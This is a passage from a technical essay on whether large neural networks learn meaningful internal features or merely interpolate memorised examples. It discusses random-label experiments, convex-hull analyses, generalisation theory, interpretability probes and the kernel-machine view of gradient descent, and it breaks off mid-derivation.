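# Whether large neural networks learn meaningful internal features or only interpolate memorised examples

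## What the two sides claim and what would tell them apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks recognise faces, play Go and write essays, but researchers disagree about what the fitting produces inside them. One camp holds that a trained network contains internal quantities that stand for things in its domain, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. The other holds that the network answers by blending training examples that resemble the input, and that people who find concepts inside it are mostly reading their own into it. The disagreement matters in practice because a network that blends examples ought to fail on inputs that don't resemble them, while one that has captured the regularity behind the examples may keep working. Neither view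 covers a network that follows a general procedure that goes wrong in rare cases, or one that depends on quantities that predict well but mean nothing to a person.

### How training works, and what a feature is

Consider a network that sorts photographs into cats and everything else. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel, so a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784. The list passes through a stack of layers. Layer *j* multiplies the incoming list by a grid of weights *W*, adds a further list of adjustable numbers *b*, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to every entry:

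x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j)

The most common choice of σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number in the resulting list is the activation of one unit in the layer for this input. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The final layer gives the answer, and the layers between it and the input are called hidden layers.

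The weights start out random. The training program gives the network examples with known correct answers, measures the error, uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce it, and moves every weight slightly. This process, called stochastic gradient descent, runs over the same examples, the training set, many times. Engineers set aside other examples, the held-out test set, that they don't use to adjust the weights. Good performance on the test set is called generalisation. A network can also do well on the training set through memorisation, which means storing information about particular examples beyond what the general pattern in the data would give it.

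Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that the input-output surface of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at their edges, so that such networks, taken literally, "really are sophisticated curve fitters". That is true of every ReLU network, good or bad, so it cannot settle whether a network has learned meaningful features. A curve may pass through the data points because it follows the law that produced them or because it was fitted to each point individually, so the interesting question is what the hidden layers compute.

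A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. In the cat network, "cat" is a directly supervised feature because the labels specify it. If a direction in a hidden layer tracks whether an ear is visible, and ears were never labelled or supplied as a separate input, then the ear feature is not directly supervised. The condition on inputs is needed because a network can represent a property it is given without having learned to detect it. Representations of territory in Go networks are the best-known candidates for features that are not directly supervised.

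### Three things "interpolation" can mean

Statisticians say that a model interpolates when it reproduces every training label exactly, which is also called zero-error fitting. In convex-hull interpolation, the new input is a weighted average of training inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to one. On a number line, this means the new input lies between the smallest and largest training inputs. In similarity-weighted prediction, the model computes its answer by adding up contributions from stored training examples, each weighted by how similar that example is to the new input.

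The difference between learning features and interpolating memorised examples shows up even in a toy case. Suppose we compare three simple programs on a training set that pairs the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 1, 4 and 9. The averaging program predicts a weighted average of the stored outputs. An example gets full weight if its input equals the new input, and the weight halves with each unit of distance between them.

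| Program | New input and answer | Reproduces all training labels? | New input between training inputs? | Similarity-weighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the input | 10 → 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Multiply by 4, subtract 3 | 2.5 → 7 | No (gives 5 for 2) | Yes | No |
| Average the stored labels | 10 → 6.4 | No (gives 4.5 for 2) | No | Yes |

The squaring program fits its data perfectly, so statisticians would call it an interpolator, but it also contains the rule. The averaging program is far off at 10 because none of its stored examples are close to 10. The criticism that networks "merely interpolate" is therefore much stronger if it means that they predict by weighting stored examples by similarity than if it means that they fit their data with zero error. Freeborn also describes a looser usage, from the AI researcher François Chollet, in which interpolation takes place along the lower-dimensional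 surface, or latent manifold, on which natural data such as photographs tend to lie.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made zero-error fitting a famous puzzle with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on it with the settings unchanged, and the networks still reached zero training error. The random labels had no relation to the images, so learning them could not help a network classify new photographs.

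One of these networks, a small version of a design called Inception with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy whether the labels were true or random. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where blind guessing would give 10%. The team had switched off the usual regularisers, techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise. Switching two of them on raised the true-label test score only to 89.05%. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. Training accuracy still reached 95.20% on a much larger set of about a million randomly labelled images in 1,000 categories.

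The result undercut the standard explanation of generalisation. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when the learner can choose from only a limited set of functions. A network with more weights than examples can express far too many functions for that guarantee to apply, but gradient descent might still reach only a modest subset of them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this the difference between nominal and effective capacity, and they explain why the experiment rules out this possibility. If training could reach only a simple set of functions, it would have failed on random labels, but it succeeded. A limited capacity to memorise therefore cannot explain the 85.75%.

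The network's capacity to memorise does not show that it memorises real photographs as well. Capacity concerns which functions training can reach across all possible labellings, and the function it does reach depends on the labels it gets. A bare lookup table could not classify a new photograph, whereas this network classified most of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly every time, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a network picking up the remaining signal while fitting the noisy part by brute force. On that reading, the same network memorised and generalised during the same training run.

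But the experiment gives no particular support to learned features either. Take the crudest similarity method, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. As long as the set contains no duplicates, each training image is its own nearest neighbour, so the method scores 100% on the training set under any labels whatever. On new images it does better than chance if the labels were true and no better than chance if they were random. That is the same pattern. Kernel machines, which predict by similarity-weighted sums, behave alike: Zhang and colleagues found that some of them generalise well on small data sets with no regularisation, and Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Mikhail Belkin and others in which kernel machines reach zero training error and still generalise. (There is a claim that every trained network is, mathematically, a kernel machine, which would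 make the resemblance less surprising.)

Later theory has not filled the gap either. Belkin and others found that as a model grows, its test error falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. A popular explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, while the new accounts rely on the simplicity of the one function that training picks. They know of no theorem that ties this second kind of simplicity to generalisation, and how simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it. If they are right, error rates and general theory do not settle what a network has learned, and researchers have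 to examine its internal workings to find out.

### The positions people hold

The fullest statement of the interpolation view comes from neuroscience. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks both succeed by "direct fit", which means adjusting millions of parameters to millions of examples without modelling the rules that generated those examples. They accept that such a system cannot extrapolate, but say that with dense and varied enough data it seldom needs to, because nearly every new input falls inside the "interpolation zone" that the training examples span. They call the result a "mindless, yet powerful, form of generalization". In one demonstration, they trained a small network on 10,000 points from a sine wave between −5 and 5 and tested it between −15 and 15. Its predictions for new points were as good as the true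 formula's within the training range, but poor outside it.

Their larger example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that converts an image of 145,200 numbers into a list of 128 and is trained to give pictures of the same person similar lists. It learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and reaches 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks, which Hasson and colleagues attribute to the density of the sample. They warn against treating structure in the 128 numbers as a property of the network, since it mostly reflects structure in the world. The warning is fair but does not obviously count against the other side, because numbers that reflect who is in the picture, whatever the lighting or angle, are what a learned feature would look like. Here the feature was directly supervised, since the labels identified each person.

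Later work in the direct-fit tradition largely accepts this. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), direct-fit models learn no simple rules, yet with enough data their representations approximate the objects and scenes behind the image on the retina. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) adds that network size also matters, since the smallest of the networks it compares largely failed to learn shape perception, while larger versions of the same design developed it. The two sides still disagree about whether networks find compact rules, and whether anything they find holds outside the range of the training data.

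The best-known criticism of language models, which are networks trained to predict text, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They describe such a model as a stochastic parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning. They argue that language pairs form with meaning, that training text supplies only form, and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they cannot help hearing an intention behind fluent prose. They also cite studies that removed superficial cues from test questions, which they take to show that the models had answered without understanding.

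They conclude that generated text has no communicative intent, no model of the reader's state of mind and no model of the world behind it. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That bears on intent and on the reader, but it does much less to rule out a model of the world, because a network might predict text about chess or geography more easily if it kept track of the board or the map. Whether any network does so is an empirical question. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later set of questions and answers about the phrase, Bender describes it as one attempt to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to synthesise text, and denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot".

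The case for learned features comes from interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) base an argument on its findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start by observing that a training goal reveals little about how a network meets it. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, by its colour, by its city and in hundreds of languages, and a network that connects all of these to one internal quantity, or feature, can better predict what comes next. Beckmann and Queloz call this conceptual understanding. They say a network has state-of-the-world understanding if it also links such features into facts and updates them as things change. Principled understanding is their term for replacing a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that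 connects them.

They say that language models also use verbatim recall, word-sequence statistics and shallow rules of thumb alongside the more sophisticated mechanisms. It therefore seems better to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether networks "really" understand.

Freeborn reaches a mixed verdict by another route, and he sets language models aside as a harder case. He measures memorisation by length of description. Let L(H) be the length of a description of the model, L(D|H) the length of whatever one must still add to recover the data, and L(D) the length of the data written out in full. A model has found some pattern only if

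L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

A lookup table never meets this condition because it grows with every example, while a model that has the rule stays roughly the same size. Freeborn adds that compression is not sufficient, since a network can compress its training photographs by relying on backgrounds that happen to correlate with the right answer. He thinks deep networks often do capture real patterns, but as many locally reliable fragments with few unifying principles, and with internal variables that do not match the natural variables of the domain. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

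### Four grades of evidence

Anyone who claims that the cat network has a feature for visible ears should at least show that the property can be decoded from the network's activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small model trained to read a property from a layer. They run photographs with known ear labels through the trained network, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. A high score shows that a small model can extract the information from the activations. But the photograph already contained that information, and some of it would reach the activations even if the weights were random, so the score means little until the same probe has done worse on an untrained network. A powerful probe may also work out the property itself, so researchers tend to prefer linear probes.

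A good score also does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information. Beckmann and Queloz first require a feature to be sensitive, meaning it responds to the many forms in which a thing appears, and specific, meaning it responds at full strength only to that thing. Even if a feature meets both requirements, they note, a sceptic can reply that any model that compresses its data efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data.

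To show that the network uses the property, researchers must intervene by changing the activation, leaving everything else alone, and observing the output. If pushing the activations along the supposed ear direction raises the cat score, the direction causally influences the answer. In the case that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, Adly Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then described its own physical form as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive the output, but weaker evidence about ordinary operation, where the feature never takes such values. A more informative intervention would set the activation to the value it would have if the fact were different, and check that the answer changes to match.

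A feature may pass both tests and still hold only on familiar inputs. The direct-fit view and the stronger claims for learned rules predict different results on unfamiliar inputs, so tests on such inputs matter a lot in the dispute. These tests are hard to design, because whether an input is unfamiliar depends on how one describes it. Freeborn recounts an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones, even though each odd number sits between two even ones on the number line, well inside the training range. A network that fails far from its training data, as the sine-wave network did, may also still have learned something worth calling a feature for inputs closer to that data.

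The last grade is a match with a human concept. It does not rank above the others, because a network could compute something, use it, and rely on it successfully in new conditions even if people have no word for it. Researchers can train probes only for properties that someone has labelled, so probing may understate what a network has learned if its variables cut across human categories, as Freeborn expects many to do.

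## What interpolation needs when inputs have many dimensions

Blending stored examples works well when the examples lie close together. If a thermometer showed 14 degrees at noon and 16 degrees at one o'clock, 15 is a sensible guess for half past twelve. But a photograph or a Go position takes hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe, and the more numbers an input has, the more examples it takes to keep neighbours close. The number of examples needed grows so fast that no data set could be large enough. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality, and it is the basis of a common argument against the interpolation view. The argument has some force, but it is weaker than it first appears.

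### How fast the numbers grow

Suppose that a function takes inputs between 0 and 1, and that accurate prediction requires a stored example every 0.1 along each input. With one input, about ten examples are enough. With two inputs, the examples have to fill a square, which takes about 100, and with *d* inputs it takes about 10^d. A grey image of 784 pixels would require about 10^784 examples. But if the output depends only on one direction in this space, such as the average brightness, and we know this in advance, about ten examples spread along that direction are enough for any *d*.

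Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 10^172, possible arrangements. A network trained on a billion games of 300 moves each would have trained on 3 × 10^11 positions, or roughly one arrangement in 10^161. This ratio exaggerates the difficulty, because the rules forbid many arrangements and sensible players would never reach most of the others. Still, a network that plays well in new positions can't be looking up whole board positions.

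There is also a standard formula for how quickly error can fall. If *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of inputs and *s* the smoothness of the function, then the expected squared error, leaving out the noise that no method can remove, shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

For *s* up to 1, smoothness *s* means that moving the input by a small distance *r* changes the output by at most a constant times r^s. Functions with larger *s* can be differentiated more times before they become rough. The formula gives the best worst-case guarantee that any method can offer when only the function's smoothness is known.

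*Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) sketches where the formula comes from, using a method that averages the labels of the *k* nearest stored examples. Averaging reduces the error from noise to about 1/k, but a larger *k* brings in examples from further away. The *k* nearest of *n* examples lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so using them adds an error of about (k/n)^(2s/d). The best *k* makes the two errors about equal, which gives k ≈ n^(2s/(2s+d)) and hence the formula. The exponent 1/d is what makes high dimensions difficult, because halving the distance to the neighbours takes 2^d times as many examples.

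To cut the error by a factor of ten, the method needs 10^(1+d/2s) times as much data, where *d* is the number of inputs and *s* measures the function's smoothness. With *s* = 1, that is about 32 times as much for one input, a million times as much for ten inputs and 10^393 times as much for 784. If the function is so smooth that *s* is half of *d*, the factor is 100 in any number of dimensions, although plain averaging of neighbours can't exploit that much smoothness. A function of many inputs can therefore still be learned, but some other property of the function has to make up for the missing examples.

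### Almost every new image lies outside the hull

In the second sense of interpolation, a new input must be a weighted average of training inputs. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training set. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) asked how often new inputs fall within this hull. They count an input inside the hull or on its boundary as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation. They treat this question separately from whether the model fits its training labels exactly.

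In 1988, Bárány and Füredi proved a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a *d*-dimensional ball. If *N* points are drawn and then one more, the probability that the extra point falls inside the convex hull of the others tends to one as *d* grows if *N* is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if *N* is below it. For *d* = 100, this threshold is about 10^13. A point lies outside the hull if it is further out than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions. The theorem is about balls and very large *d*, so the threshold is only a rough guide for photographs.

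Interpolation can need exponentially many samples even when the data lie near a latent manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, as real images may. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial points along a single winding curve, which is one-dimensional but turns through many dimensions. The sample size needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. When they placed the data in a flat four-dimensional space instead, adding dimensions around it made no difference.

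They then turned to three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and the much larger ImageNet. They either cut growing patches from the centre of each image or blurred and shrank the whole image to a chosen number of pixels. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels rose, and became negligible long before the images reached full size.

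Perhaps networks interpolate in their hidden layers rather than among pixels. To check this, Balestriero and colleagues passed the images through ResNet18, an image network, recorded a vector of 512 activations for each image, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. They did this with a network trained on ImageNet and with one with random weights. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull.

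| Images | Random weights, 10 / 20 / 30 activations | Trained weights, 10 / 20 / 30 activations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94 / 21 / 0 | 95 / 52 / 14 |
| CIFAR | 88 / 23 / 0 | 92 / 21 / 0 |
| ImageNet | 91 / 30 / 3 | 90 / 26 / 1 |

With 30 activations, almost nothing is left inside the hull, which supports their claim. But for photographs, the trained and untrained networks give nearly the same figures, even though only the trained one can classify anything. For digits there is a gap, but the results vary a lot with the choice of activations. The measure therefore hardly reflects what training did to make the network useful. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalises, and hope for a better geometric definition.

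*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that, on this definition, generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation. It is less clear how far outside the hull new images lie. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training images, but not too far from it. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that test images also lie outside the hull in the spaces that trained networks extract, and that the distance there is not negligible.

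The most direct criticism comes from Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. Suppose two units respond to the position of a dot on a line, each with a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a different place. If the training data are two positions and the test data are positions between them, every test point on the line lies inside the hull of the training points. When the two activations are plotted against each other, however, the positions trace an arc, and the hull of the two training points is the straight segment joining its ends. Every test point now lies outside the hull, although only the coordinates have changed.

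Bonnasse-Gahot looked for better coordinates in small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained an autoencoder on the activations of the last hidden layer, which had 128 units. An autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. When he fed the rebuilt activations back into the original network, classification accuracy stayed about the same even with a middle layer of only four or eight numbers. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers about half did, so he could check whether being inside helped. Being inside the hull was an unreliable predictor of correct classification. Closeness to a training example usually predicted it well, except in plain networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly anyway.

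Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this kind of argument. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and showed that eight popular methods of compressing data to two dimensions make the corners look like cases of interpolation. Both results seem right, because hull membership depends on the coordinates and a curved change of coordinates can alter it. Bonnasse-Gahot's coordinates matter more for the wider dispute because they describe the last hidden layer of a trained network. He also found that better networks needed fewer coordinates there. If such a network interpolates, it does so between representations it first had to compute from the pixels, and a defender of learned features could accept that description.

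The hull result therefore rules out one version of the interpolation view, in which a network handles new images because they are pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of training images. Hasson and colleagues' "interpolation zone" can't be a convex hull in pixel space. But the result doesn't rule out similarity-weighted prediction. A program that copies the label of the most similar stored image can label any image, inside the hull or outside it, and will often be right if it measures similarity in the respects that matter for the label.

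### Fitting the noise and still predicting well

Zero-error fitting, the first sense of interpolation, raises a separate puzzle because a model that reproduces every label also reproduces the errors in real labels. Suppose each label is the true value plus independent noise with variance σ². At a training input, a zero-error model's prediction is off by the noise in the training label. A new measurement at the same input has its own noise, so the model's expected squared error in predicting it is 2σ², compared with σ² for someone who knew the true value. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's working notes, points out that this result is the same for every zero-error model, since such models can differ only at inputs that weren't in the training set.

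Mitra gives an example in which the damage stays local. The program averages the labels of the *k* nearest stored examples, and the *i*-th nearest gets the weight

w_i = (r_{k+1}/r_i)^δ − 1

where r_i is its distance from the new input and δ is a small positive constant. At a stored input the distance is zero, so the weight becomes infinite and the program returns that example's label exactly, noise included. A short distance away, the other neighbours take over and their noise largely averages out. A graph of the predictions follows the true function closely except for narrow spikes at the stored examples. As the data grow, the error approaches the best possible at the rate given earlier, so the program remembers every noisy label and still predicts as well as any method could in the limit. It is also similarity-weighted prediction in its purest form, without any learned features.

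Double descent, in which test error rises and then falls a second time as models grow, has a fairly simple explanation in linear models. When a model has as many adjustable weights as examples, typically only one setting of the weights fits every label, and its predictions have to swing wildly to fit the noise. With many more weights, countless settings fit every label. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and its predictions swing much less.

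How well that smallest fit predicts depends on the data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where a model fits the noise but is right almost everywhere else, from a tempered kind that clearly reduces accuracy and a catastrophic kind that ruins the predictions. For linear models, the smallest fit is provably close to optimal if the inputs vary suitably across directions. Roughly, a few directions with strong variation should carry the signal, and a very large number of weak directions should absorb the noise. A new input has only a small component along any one weak direction, so the noise fitted there has little effect on the prediction.

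Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to neural networks. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers up to 150, fitted with a penalty that increases with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ_j γ^j w_j², with γ > 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of the *j*-th power. The model is flexible enough to fit pure noise perfectly, but it will fit a straight line to data that lie on one, because higher powers are penalised more heavily. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. He also shows that a Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, fits noisy labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly and still generalises reasonably well, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. However, he counts representation learning among the things that set neural networks apart.

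Double descent may also matter less for large models than its fame suggests. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that it appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a bad measure for networks. They also note that ordinary regularisation tends to remove it, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it.

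### How many parameters a smooth fit requires

Fitting *n* labels generally takes about *n* adjustable numbers, yet engineers use far more. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit requires them. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A model with a large *L* can change its answer sharply after a tiny change to the image. For a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* examples with *d* inputs more closely than the noise allows an honest predictor to, they show that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

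L ≥ √(nd/p)

With *p* = *n*, the constant is at least about √*d*, or 28 for a 784-pixel image. Keeping it fixed as *d* grows requires about *nd* parameters. For the 60,000 images in MNIST, that is roughly 47 million parameters, compared with 60,000 if the fit can be arbitrarily jagged.

The proof relies on a property of many high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes almost the same value at nearly every point. If the labels are random, each +1 or −1, a given function with Lipschitz constant *L* fits all *n* of them with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²). The chance that any of *M* such functions fits is at most *M* times that. A model with *p* parameters of reasonable size can represent effectively about e^p different functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless *p* is at least nd/L². Bubeck and Sellke extend this argument to labels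 that are only partly noise. The theorem requires some noise and doesn't cover networks with enormous weights.

Someone might take this as a sign that large networks use their extra parameters for something better than memorising. But Bubeck and Sellke describe a pure memoriser that comes close to their limit. It stores every training input x_i with its label y_i, and computes

f(x) = Σ_i g(‖x − x_i‖) y_i

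where *g* is a smooth bump that equals 1 at distance zero and vanishes from distance 1 onwards. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost always more than 1 apart, so the bumps don't interfere with each other and the function returns every label exactly. It is smooth, and it uses only n(d+1) parameters. It is also useless, because a new random point is almost always more than 1 away from every stored point, and the function returns zero. So the law explains why a smooth fit has to be large, without implying that a large smooth fit has learned anything.

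Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. If MNIST images effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions rather than 784, the law predicts that a robust model needs 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments by others, accuracy under small deliberate distortions jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The prediction matches these results only loosely, but better than the roughly 10^4 parameters that the old rule of one parameter per example would suggest.

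### Where the similarity measure comes from

The bump memoriser fails on new inputs because it measures similarity by plain distance in the input space, and by that measure no stored example is similar to them. This is the real difficulty that the curse of dimensionality creates for the interpolation view. Suppose each input has 100 numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the output depends only on the first. A program stores 1,000 examples and predicts by copying the output of the nearest one. The first number contributes on average just 1% of the squared distance between two inputs, so the nearest example is nearest mainly because of the 99 numbers that don't affect the output. It is also only about a fifth closer than a typical example. If the program measures distance by the first number alone, the same examples and copying rule give excellent predictions, so the improvement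 comes entirely from the similarity measure.

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a precise version of this dependence. They consider methods that choose, from some space of functions, the one that fits the training data exactly with the smallest norm, where the norm is a measure of size that the analyst chooses. They make no assumption that old and new data come from the same distribution, since nobody can verify such an assumption. For a broad class of spaces they prove that

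error on new data ≤ D² × (‖f_both‖² − ‖f_train‖²)

f_train is the function of smallest norm that fits the training data, and f_both is the function of smallest norm that fits the training data and the new data together. D² is the largest average squared value on the new inputs that a function of norm 1 can have if it is zero at every training input. If D² is large, functions that agree on the training data can still differ greatly on the new inputs. D therefore measures how different the new inputs are from the training inputs, but it also depends on the function space and the norm, so the same two data sets can be close under one choice and far apart under another.

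Saying that a network "only interpolates" therefore doesn't fully explain its success on inputs with many dimensions. Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that, in any number of dimensions, infinitely many functions pass through a finite set of points, so even a prediction between two neighbours needs an assumption such as smoothness or simplicity. Closeness on the number line is usually enough of an assumption with one input, but usually not with hundreds, so anyone who says that a network blends examples still has to explain why it treats the right examples as similar. If it does so because its hidden layers respond to features such as ears and wheels, then the same network can be described as blending examples and as learning features.

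A sceptic can reply that the right similarity measure may come from elsewhere, since engineers supply part of it through the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. With this kind of design, the figure of 10^172 matters much less in Go. A three-by-three patch of points has only 3^9 = 19,683 possible arrangements, so a training set could easily include each one many times. A program that scored each patch from memory and added up the scores would handle boards it had never seen, without any internal representation of territory.

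Mitra estimates that if natural inputs effectively have about ten dimensions, a million examples are enough for 90% accuracy, and data sets of that size are now routine. He grants that learning representations may help in practice, but argues that the success of methods like his shows it isn't necessary when data are plentiful. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* gives this some support. It reports that in tasks where deep learning has no advantage over simple models, test inputs are barely outside the convex hull of the training data. The data in such tasks seem to be easy enough for a crude measure of similarity to work.

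Mitra's estimate is very sensitive to the number of dimensions, though. By the same formula, 15 dimensions require about 300 million examples and 20 require 10^11. Bubeck and Sellke's guess for MNIST starts at 15 dimensions, but MNIST has only 60,000 images. The formula ignores constants and assumes the worst function of its class, so this doesn't refute Mitra, but it suggests that closeness among raw inputs is often not enough. Bonnasse-Gahot's lower figure of four to eight dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because he measured it near the output of a trained network. At least some of the structure in a network's internal responses comes from training rather than architecture. Wilson cites work by Nate Gruver and others on vision transformers, image networks that lack the built-in rule of convolution. After training, their internal responses can follow a shift of the image even more faithfully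 than those of convolutional networks do, although this consistency is much simpler than a concept such as an ear.

General theory can't tell us much more, because none of these results is about the weights of a particular network. The learning rate describes the hardest function in a class, the hull theorem describes the data, and Bubeck and Sellke's law holds for every function that a model of a given size can express. If a network predicts well on inputs with many dimensions, the theory implies that some structure made up for the missing examples, but it doesn't identify that structure or show whether a person would recognise it. For example, a Go network could avoid needing examples of all 10^172 board arrangements either by adding up remembered patches or by working out who controls each area.

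Researchers can study the similarity measure that a trained network uses, for instance by comparing how two inputs would change its weights during training. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) did this for a network trained on MNIST and tested on printed digits. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits resembled the training digits by this measure, which the paper interprets as evidence that the network mainly interpolates. But the measure depends on the trained weights, so this finding doesn't show how much of the measure training created. This question matters most in tasks such as sparse parity, where measures fixed before training do badly, and in image generation, where mathematicians can write down exactly what a pure memoriser would produce.

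## Whether a trained network is a weighted sum of its training examples

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) derives a similarity measure and proves that any model trained by gradient descent with very small steps can be written as a sum over its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. Domingos thought this cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. The theorem covers a very wide class of models, but the doubt doesn't follow from it, because training itself shapes the similarity measure.

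### How each example moves a prediction

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, assumed for simplicity to be a single number. The output depends on the list of weights w, which changes during training. The gradient ∇f(x) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output at x rises as that weight increases. The training inputs are x_1 to x_m. Let e_i(t) be the rate, at training time t, at which the loss on x_i rises as the output f(x_i) increases. If the loss is half the squared error, e_i(t) is the output minus the correct answer.

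Gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights continuously in the direction that reduces the total loss:

dw/dt = −Σ_i e_i(t) ∇f(x_i)

When the weights move, so does the output at every other input. By the chain rule, the output at a new input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dw/dt, which gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i e_i(t) K_t(x, x_i), where K_t(x, x_i) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i)

Domingos calls K_t the tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights affect the output at x and at x_i in the same direction, so that correcting an error on the training example also moves the answer to the new input. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives

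f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σ_i ∫ e_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt

Here f_0 is the network before training. For the last step, Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, x_i) = ∫ K_t(x, x_i) dt, the total similarity of the two inputs over the whole of training. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_i a_i(x) P(x, x_i), where a_i(x) = −∫ e_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt / P(x, x_i)

The weight a_i(x) is the average of −e_i over training, weighted by how similar the two inputs were at each moment. The same argument works for stochastic gradient descent if each example contributes only at the steps that use it. Real training takes steps of finite size, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, showed that the resulting error is on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives a version for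 classifiers that is exact with finite steps.

### What the formula leaves open

Suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = wx, starts from w = 0 and trains on the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with targets 2, 4 and 6. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel is x times x_i. Training takes w to 2, so the model learns to double its input and outputs 200 for the input 100. According to the formula, the three examples contribute 14.3, 57.1 and 128.6 to this output. The same function can therefore be both a weighted sum over its training examples and a general rule that holds far outside the training range.

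The similarity measure can also change a lot as the network learns. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit, whose activation is h(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 and whose output is v·h(x). Its tangent kernel is

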